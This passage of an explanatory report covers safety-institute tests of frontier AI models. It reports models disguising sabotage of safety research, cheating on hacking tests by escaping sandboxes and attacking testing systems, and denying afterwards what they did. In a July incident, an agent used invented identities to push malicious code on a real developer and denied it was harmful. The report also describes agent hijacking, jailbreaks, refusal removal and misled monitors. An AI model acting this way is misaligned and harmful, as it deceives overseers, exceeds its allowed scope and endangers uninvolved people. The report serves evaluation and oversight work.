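| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | Not applicable |

The institute uses "disguised" to mean that the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work to the user as harmless. The 65% rate for Mythos Preview applies only to a small part of its runs, but it is far above the other models' rates, and AISI doesn't know why.

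The test is somewhat artificial, because a model may never inherit a half-finished act of sabotage in real use. It could happen when one model takes over another's work on a shared project. The institute doesn't know whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, did worse, according to a second-hand account. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, reports in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that UK AISI found the model about seven times more likely than its older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The ratio doesn't show how common the behaviour is. A sevenfold increase from 0.1% would still be less than 1%, but from 7% it would be about half of all runs.

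### Could the models tell that it was a test?

A model might behave well in these scenarios only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and UK AISI measured it in two ways.

The institute first measured how often models mentioned, without being asked, that they might be in a test. A language model searched their output, and their written reasoning where the institute had access to it, for any mention of a test, and people reviewed the passages it flagged. Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but this is very weak evidence because the testers couldn't see its reasoning and it writes little while using tools.

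A model may mention that it could be in a test without believing that it is. Souly and colleagues saw models raise the possibility, do the task anyway and later reason as if the situation were real. A model could also suspect a test without writing down its suspicion.

The second method was to ask the models directly. For comparison, the testers used records of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In one version, a model saw two records side by side and had to say which was more likely to come from a test, so guessing would be right half the time. In the other, the testers loaded a single record as the model's own recent history and asked whether it came from a test.

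The researchers also ran their colleagues' everyday tasks through the simulation, so that real and simulated records involved the same kind of work. None of the three Claude models did much better than guessing when asked to pick the simulated record from a pair, and some did worse. Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 62%. The models could reliably pick out the simulated record when it came from a sabotage scenario. Their explanations often cited an unusually sensitive situation and unusually high stakes.

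The simulation was fairly convincing, but the nature of the sabotage tasks revealed that it was a test. The April tests had the same problem. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use.

Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models the most dangerous jobs. They argue that it would matter less if test tasks matched those in real use. A model that suspects a test whenever it gets sensitive work would then be just as suspicious in its real job, and would presumably behave the same way.

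### How much can a clean result rule out?

Suppose a model went through each of the 297 scenarios once and never sabotaged anything. If its true rate of sabotage in such scenarios were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99²⁹⁷, or about 5%. Seeing none would be good evidence that the rate is below about 1%. A company that uses a model for 10,000 research tasks may need a lower rate, since 1% would mean 100 cases of sabotage.

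Evaluation awareness weakens the result further. If a model always behaved well when it suspected a test, and it suspected a test in 90% of the scenarios, only about 30 scenarios would show how it acts when it thinks the work is real. Finding no sabotage in those 30 is compatible with a rate of almost 10%, because a model that sabotaged 9.5% of the time would also have about a 5% chance of showing none (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the model recognised every scenario as a test, we would learn nothing from the test about its behaviour in real use.

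These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has shown that the tested models behave well only when they suspect a test. A model that can identify a test when asked also may not notice one during its work. But a model could hold back for other reasons, for instance if it sabotages work only when confident that nobody will catch it. The scenarios also leave out some forms of sabotage, such as planting flaws in a company's software.

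The clean results are still evidence against a crude or frequent tendency to sabotage. In most of the first study's scenarios, a second model tried to provoke sabotage and could start again when an approach failed.

### Cheating in hacking tests

The evidence of cheating is much more direct, because the testers saw it happen. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, examined records from capture-the-flag tests in which nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut.

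A language model monitored each run by reading the full sequence of actions and any available reasoning, and marked any attempt to cheat. The testers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by checking it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases. This assumes that few false alarms remain, since those would push the rates up.

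The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives each model's rate of attempted cheating. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The other models probably had 475 runs each too, since their rates all correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 475. The confidence intervals below are based on that assumption.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | 95% confidence interval |
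|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11.3% to 17.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 9.9% to 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 8.8% to 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 6.8% to 12.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.6% |

The intervals for GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview don't overlap, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Models next to each other in the table could easily change places if the institute repeated the tests. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they assume every run is independent, but some tasks may lead a model to cheat on every attempt.

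UK AISI doesn't say which of these runs took place before a model's release. It found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how much it cheats, and thinks that the way a developer trains a model has a large effect.

Models often searched the internet for solutions. They also attacked computers that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, and probed the testing software for the answer. Some tried several of these in one run. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly searched online or attacked other systems, while the Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of their isolated environment.

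In one case, the testers had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage and leaked nothing. The institute thinks it could have worked against less secure systems. One week after publishing the study, UK AISI discovered that agents in another test had acted against real people and organisations. In September, it reported unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations.

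### Asking the models and reading their reasoning

UK AISI tried to detect cheating by asking models about it afterwards, and found this unreliable. The models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong in less than half of cases. Even when a model acknowledged an action that the institute counted as cheating, it often said the rules allowed it.

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works, didn't reliably reveal cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all for 87% of its cheating actions. The model controls how much it reasons before each step, so the missing reasoning doesn't necessarily mean it was hiding anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it didn't have full access to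 their reasoning.

The testers saw models reason about whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether using a particular control interface would break the rules, and then chose a different forbidden action.

### Bad intent or a side effect of training?

UK AISI says it uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. It suggests that some models may have misunderstood the rules, which would explain why they described forbidden actions as allowed.

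Training could produce this behaviour without any intention to deceive. Developers often train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an automatic check may not distinguish an honest solution from a shortcut. CAISI noted in late 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described programming agents that learned during training to make software tests pass without doing the work. A model rewarded for this may carry the habit into an institute's tests. The lack of a clear link between capability and cheating fits this explanation, since developers train their models differently.

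Misunderstanding can't explain every case, though, because some models considered the rule before breaking it. Similarly, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

Still, a model can knowingly break a rule without trying to mislead the testers. The closest these studies come to evidence of deception is Mythos Preview's tendency to disguise sabotage, but the testers had written the beginning of that sabotage themselves.

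Cheating can do harm whatever its cause. If an AI research assistant takes a shortcut that makes a safety experiment appear to succeed, the company may rely on a protection that doesn't work, as it could if the assistant had deliberately sabotaged the experiment.

### What cheating does to a score

Successful cheating inflates a model's score, and CAISI measured how often it had happened in the institute's earlier tests. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in December 2025, define cheating as any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works in practice. They used a language model to search the records of those tests, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. All the models they name were public by then.

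Cheating was worst on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known software flaw. In at least 4.8% of runs, the agent succeeded by cheating. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to trap a server in an endless loop by sending it a specially designed request. The model instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the automatic scorer counted this as a success.

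If a model appeared to solve 20% of such tasks but 4.8 percentage points came from cheating, its real success rate would be 15.2%, and nearly a quarter of its apparent successes would be false.

On other tests, the effect was much smaller. In Cybench, the set of hacking challenges used in the joint British and American tests, 0.3% of runs succeeded through cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions online in three runs, and its older o3 model did so in one. CAISI found no successful cheating by the other models, most of which were older or less capable. This kind of cheating can exaggerate progress because newer models may be better at finding the answers.

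CAISI's percentages are lower than UK AISI's partly because CAISI counts only successful cheating, while UK AISI counts attempts. In CAISI's records, failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag, but none guessed correctly.

UK AISI says its staff manually review the records behind all its published capability results, and that as far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results. That assurance depends on the reviewers noticing every case, and they are more likely to notice a crude shortcut, such as downloading an answer, than a subtle one that looks like a legitimate attack.

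Hamin and Edelman advise testers to close loopholes and state the rules clearly in a task's instructions. Clear rules would also make it easier to tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate violation. Reviewing the records takes time, and UK AISI warns that testers under pressure to keep up with faster releases may struggle to do it properly. It says cheating has already significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

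## What happened when agents under test acted against real people and organisations?

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests went beyond the simulated network they were meant to attack and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to pressure a software developer to accept malicious code.

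### From the test to the disclosure

The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In each run, the agent had to find a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access to download tools, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block help with hacking. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 when it was tested, but only to selected organisations.

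On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, where anyone can read the project's code and suggest changes. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The behaviour had started on 25 July, so some of it went unnoticed for about three days.

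Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of them. The table combines the institute's counts with Anthropic's figure of nine Mythos 5 runs involved, from *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
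| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warned that 17 against 2 is a count, not a rate, because the institute hasn't shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Comparing runs is fairer than comparing actions, since one agent accounted for most of the actions. If the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, the chance of at least nine of the ten runs coming from the same model would be only about 2%. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't, because one agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

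The most serious run involved a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software to reach the people who use it. The agent had searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found two developers who had nothing to do with it. It wrongly concluded that if it corrupted a program one of them maintained, the corrupted copy would reach a computer inside the simulated network.

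The agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted, but the maintainer refused it. The agent used one false identity to propose the change and another to vouch for it. When another GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered its earlier work to look harmless. It also sent messages to real people and tried to hijack other people's AI coding assistants.

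GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less personal. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that Sol opened accounts with six outside internet services, got past four checks meant to keep out bots, and exposed to the public internet a malicious server it had built to attack a computer in the range.

UK AISI disclosed all this on 4 August, a week after the alert. It had first told GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind. Anthropic called its model's behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The disclosure was one of a growing number that summer about models attacking outside systems during tests, according to *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026).

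### What made it possible

Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone. UK AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of the agents' persistence on a hard task, and accepts that the test's design contributed.

In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. A nearly impossible task may well make a model more likely to use drastic methods. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge within that scope and still went beyond it.

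The institute had also not told the agents to keep their attacks off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people. It wrote that it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. The task put some computers off limits, but these belonged to the test's own network. The agent's general instructions included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", according to the institute's follow-up report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

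That report also points to summarisation as a factor. During a long run, the software periodically condenses the agent's record. In the July run, the summary called the real developers "personas" and described parts of the real world as simulated. The agent's mistake probably became harder to correct once it was in the summary from which the agent resumed work.

Finally, no system was monitoring the agents as they worked. General security monitoring raised the alert after data had left. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In March it had published a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the isolated environment they run in. In July the agents didn't try to break out, and didn't need to, because the institute had given them the internet access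 they used.

### A badly designed test or a badly behaved model?

One interpretation of the incident is that the test was mostly at fault. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* argued that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but that testers can easily set them up to carry out an attack. The other is that a well-behaved model would have left the two developers alone, however poor its instructions were.

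Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point to see whether other models would act the same way. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models under similar conditions, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because the situation was nearly the same for all four, most of that difference must come from the models rather than the test's design.

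In a follow-up published on 23 October, UK AISI tested what it would take to make Mythos 5 stop. The researchers resumed the run from the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code, and removed the misleading words from the summary. They also added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was an unrelated human and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so it could not affect anyone. Separately, the researchers asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

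When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

This gives some support to both readings. An outright ban prevented most of the attacks, and the July test contained no such ban, so better instructions would probably have made a large difference. But the 16 clarifications already included a statement that the developers were not authorised targets, and Mythos 5 attacked them anyway. Even with the ban, attacks occurred in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 30%). That rate is far too high for an agent that strangers have to rely on to leave them alone.

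Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

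These results look worse for the other models than Anthropic's 0% to 13%. The tests' different starting points may explain this. Anthropic measured how often a model began the attack, while UK AISI gave each model an attack already under way and also counted preparations for continuing it. In UK AISI's April tests, too, models that never started sabotage sometimes continued it.

### Did Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

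During the July run, Mythos 5 had considered whether its surroundings were real and written that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", according to iTnews. It still treated the developers as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model seems to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue the task.

They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was based on a project file containing instructions for Claude. Mythos 5 took this file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, although many human developers use AI assistants. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

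All the invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers treat this as a sign of bias, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The maintainer was real, so an invalid argument was always more likely to support the wrong conclusion.

A better sign is that the longer Mythos 5 worked on the attack, the more often it wrongly said that the maintainer was simulated, even as the evidence against this grew. Another language model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those 25 runs. It judged that the new information pointed against any link to the exercise in 18 of them, and towards a link in only one.

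The researchers suspect that training is the cause. If a developer rewards a model for finishing tasks, training may favour reasoning that makes finishing seem acceptable, whether or not that reasoning is true. They present this as a hypothesis because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. They also rely heavily on models' written reasoning and answers to questions, and it is unclear how to verify either.

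An independent review by METR could help with some of this. UK AISI said in August that it intended to work with METR, and by October it was giving METR the transcripts and access needed for the review. METR does not appear to have published its conclusions yet.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

The July incident came from a single exercise and couldn't show how common such behaviour is, so UK AISI built 100 simulated scenarios. In each one, a model gets a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another model, Claude Opus 5, simulates the environment, including what looks like the open internet. The model under test isn't asked to attack outsiders. The testers record whether it goes after somebody unconnected with the challenge, and how far it gets, from looking into that person's project to trying to deliver malicious code.

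The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the cyber filters off and published its first results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model's release. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra carried out an attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

For its October follow-up, UK AISI ran eight models through the scenarios, again with the filters off.

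| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
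| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rates for Astra and Sol are slightly higher than in September, but chance could easily explain the increase. With 300 runs, a rate of 32% has a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 37%. The gap between the two models is much too large to be due to chance.

The reasons in the last column affect how to interpret the low scores. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same tendencies might carry out the attack. Opus 4.8's rate may also be an underestimate, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

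Astra's result is harder to interpret than Sol's because Astra usually seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, and it might have been more careful on the real internet. In 89% of its runs, Astra's reasoning stated at some point that the results from its tools were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Astra carried out an attack in 32% of its runs, so both the statement and an attack must have occurred in at least 21% of runs, or about two-thirds of those with an attack.

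On the other hand, the attacks were outside Astra's task whether or not the targets existed, and in 99% of the runs where it attacked, its reasoning also mentioned possible real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. Their best argument is the July incident, in which Mythos 5 said that real people were part of a simulation. They also note that OpenAI found signs of this belief in 0.76% of its internal use of a related model, where the work was real.

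Evaluation awareness makes it hard to explain why the newer Claude models attacked so rarely. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct, and its successors did so much more often. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI says it can't confidently credit training.

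OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the September study. In its safety overview for Astra's release, OpenAI had claimed, based on its own tests, that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI was describing an overall rate and UK AISI tested one kind of violation in unusually tempting conditions. But the study shows that the improvement OpenAI measured didn't extend to every situation. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a caution to Astra's system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

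### Do results with the filters off apply to public products?

Both companies stressed in August that the July test conditions did not reflect ordinary use of their models, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. They have a point, because the public products have filters that might have blocked the malicious code as the agent wrote it, and most customers never ask a model to break into a network. UK AISI also has no evidence on how far the findings extend beyond hacking challenges. The 29.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would attack strangers when working for the public.

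The institute has published no comparable runs with the filters on, so their effect on that rate is unknown. The rate would fall from 29.2% to about 1.5% if the filters stopped 95% of the attacks, and to 14.6% if they stopped half.

Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A separate incident in one of Anthropic's own tests gives some reason to doubt this. The company concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in that test, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. The two statements may refer to different monitoring systems, but the incident shows how motivated reasoning could mislead a monitor as well as the model.

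Filters are added to a model, and switching them off doesn't create the tendency to attack outsiders. The results are therefore most relevant where people use powerful models with fewer restrictions. According to UK AISI, an agent used for internal research at an AI company, or in another setting with privileged access, could do harm without anyone misusing it.

### What UK AISI has changed

In its August report, the institute promised finer control over which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. Staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. They would also have to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

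Some of this is now in place. According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute has also strengthened its test systems and begun to monitor tests as they run, according to the October follow-up. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on these changes and the work that remained. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) explained in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* the principle behind the changes, which is that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

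The institute says that it is still expanding its security work. Tests with tighter limits on internet access may understate what a model can do, because a real attacker would have full access. Realistic simulations are one way around this, but Astra's ability to recognise them shows that they need to improve, and the institute says it is working on that. Checking the tasks also remains difficult. The later Zero Energy range had a configuration mistake too, though the shortcut it opened stayed inside the simulation.

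The institute is also looking for earlier incidents it may have missed, and by August it had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests. Anthropic's experience suggests that one search may not be enough. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 records, found three incidents in its own tests but left out a set of runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that when the company checked those runs in August, it found a fourth incident, from January.

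## How do Chinese open-weight models compare with American ones?

CAISI has evaluated several leading Chinese models since 2025 and each time found them less capable than the best American ones. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, and found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, performed like an American model released six months earlier. CAISI and UK AISI have both measured a smaller gap in hacking, of about four months.

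The institutes tested all of these models after their release, but the results are still useful to businesses choosing a model and to governments that want to know what anyone can now download. In America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models and to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Use of these models was also growing quickly, with downloads of DeepSeek's models up nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

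### What CAISI found in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explained that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than using the company's online service. The results therefore don't include any filters that DeepSeek adds to its service.

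In December, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released in November. CAISI compared the model's scores with those from the DeepSeek evaluation. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
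| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge in several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
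| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on all eight tests. The gap was large in hacking, where the American model solved about 80% more tasks, and very small in general knowledge. But V3.1 did better than Opus 4 in science and on both maths tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight tests. For a company that wanted to download and run a model itself, V3.1 was arguably the stronger choice for everything except hacking.

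CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but considered it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Few people had adopted it a month after release, when it had about a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

### Hijacked agents

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found a wider gap between Chinese and American models in security than in capability, including in tests of agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. CAISI had earlier built such tests on AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking.

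Agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio doesn't show how often this happened. Rates of 60% and 5% would produce the same ratio as rates of 12% and 1%, but a business might accept the risk in one case and not the other.

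Later results suggest that not all Chinese models share this weakness. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private test called HijackEval, which hides attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. The test included four malicious tasks and 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, CAISI picked the attack that worked best on practice scenarios and then measured how often it succeeded on new ones. The attack picked for GLM-5.2 never succeeded on the new scenarios.

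CAISI also used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks and tries them on a particular model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instruction, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "potentially" more robust than other Chinese models.

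### Why 8% doesn't mean that American models are secure

In its 2025 jailbreak test, CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, and the American reference models responded to 8%.

The low figure for American models is compatible with UK AISI's finding that it could jailbreak every system it attacked, because CAISI used a fixed attack that was already widely known. Such a test mostly shows whether a developer has dealt with that attack. UK AISI's experts search for any method that works, change it when it fails, and can keep going for hours. A model could block a well-known attack almost every time and still have a weakness that an expert would find the same day. The 8% is best read as a measure of how well a model resists someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet and gives up if it fails.

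Independent tests support CAISI's finding about DeepSeek, though none repeats it exactly. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all 50 worked, according to Fortune (2025). The success rate against OpenAI's o1-preview was 26%. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4 Pro for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but simple attacks got past its refusals at least 98% of the time. One of those attacks was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which still worked unchanged.

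One objection to CAISI's method is that it ran the weights on its own servers, so it would have missed any filters in DeepSeek's own service that compensated for the model's weak refusals. Struppek and colleagues used that service and found that, at least for V4 Pro, the filters did not make up for the weak refusals.

GLM-5.2 did better here too, but only on some requests. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and tried the best of 30 public jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it 10 agent tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw, without saying that the purpose was malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

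The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This agrees with CAISI's result for agents. SaferAI's biology finding is more severe than CAISI's, perhaps because SaferAI used different tasks.

### What refusals are worth in an open-weight model

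People who download a model can remove its refusals, so none of these refusal rates sets a limit on misuse. One method, called abliteration, finds the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. CAISI tested the models with their refusals intact and describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the models are to misuse.

The same applies to gpt-oss or any other American open-weight model. Much of the difference in safeguards between American and Chinese models exists because the leading American models are closed.

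The jailbreak rates still matter to a company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model, since its customers can't alter the weights. Hijacking rates matter more widely, because the person running the model has no reason to remove its defences against hijacking.

### State narratives and political language

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked their answers against a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the party's inaccurate and misleading narratives as the American reference models did.

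The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking gives rates, which are more informative than the ratio. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528's. In English they agreed with about 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. CAISI had by then added questions and talking points, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, but they suggest that the effect on users depends greatly on the language they write in.

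CAISI tested the models for Chinese government narratives but not American government ones. Its test can show that DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese narratives more than American models do, but this wouldn't make the American models politically neutral.

The Commerce Department's presentation of the 2025 results made them easier to dismiss. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But American and Chinese models nearly tied in general knowledge, and the evaluation tested foreign models from only one company, so it didn't show that foreign models in general are dangerous. Lutnick's wording doesn't affect the hijacking and jailbreak results, though, and outside tests of DeepSeek's safeguards support them. CAISI's 2026 evaluations are written in much drier language and include findings that favour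 the Chinese models.

### From test scores to months

In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it found to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI published the results on 1 May, with the estimate of an eight-month lag. It calculated the lag from test scores using a method based on item response theory.

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams. If two students answer different sets of questions, their raw marks aren't comparable, because one set may be harder. The theory solves this by estimating the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that model i solves task j is:

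p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

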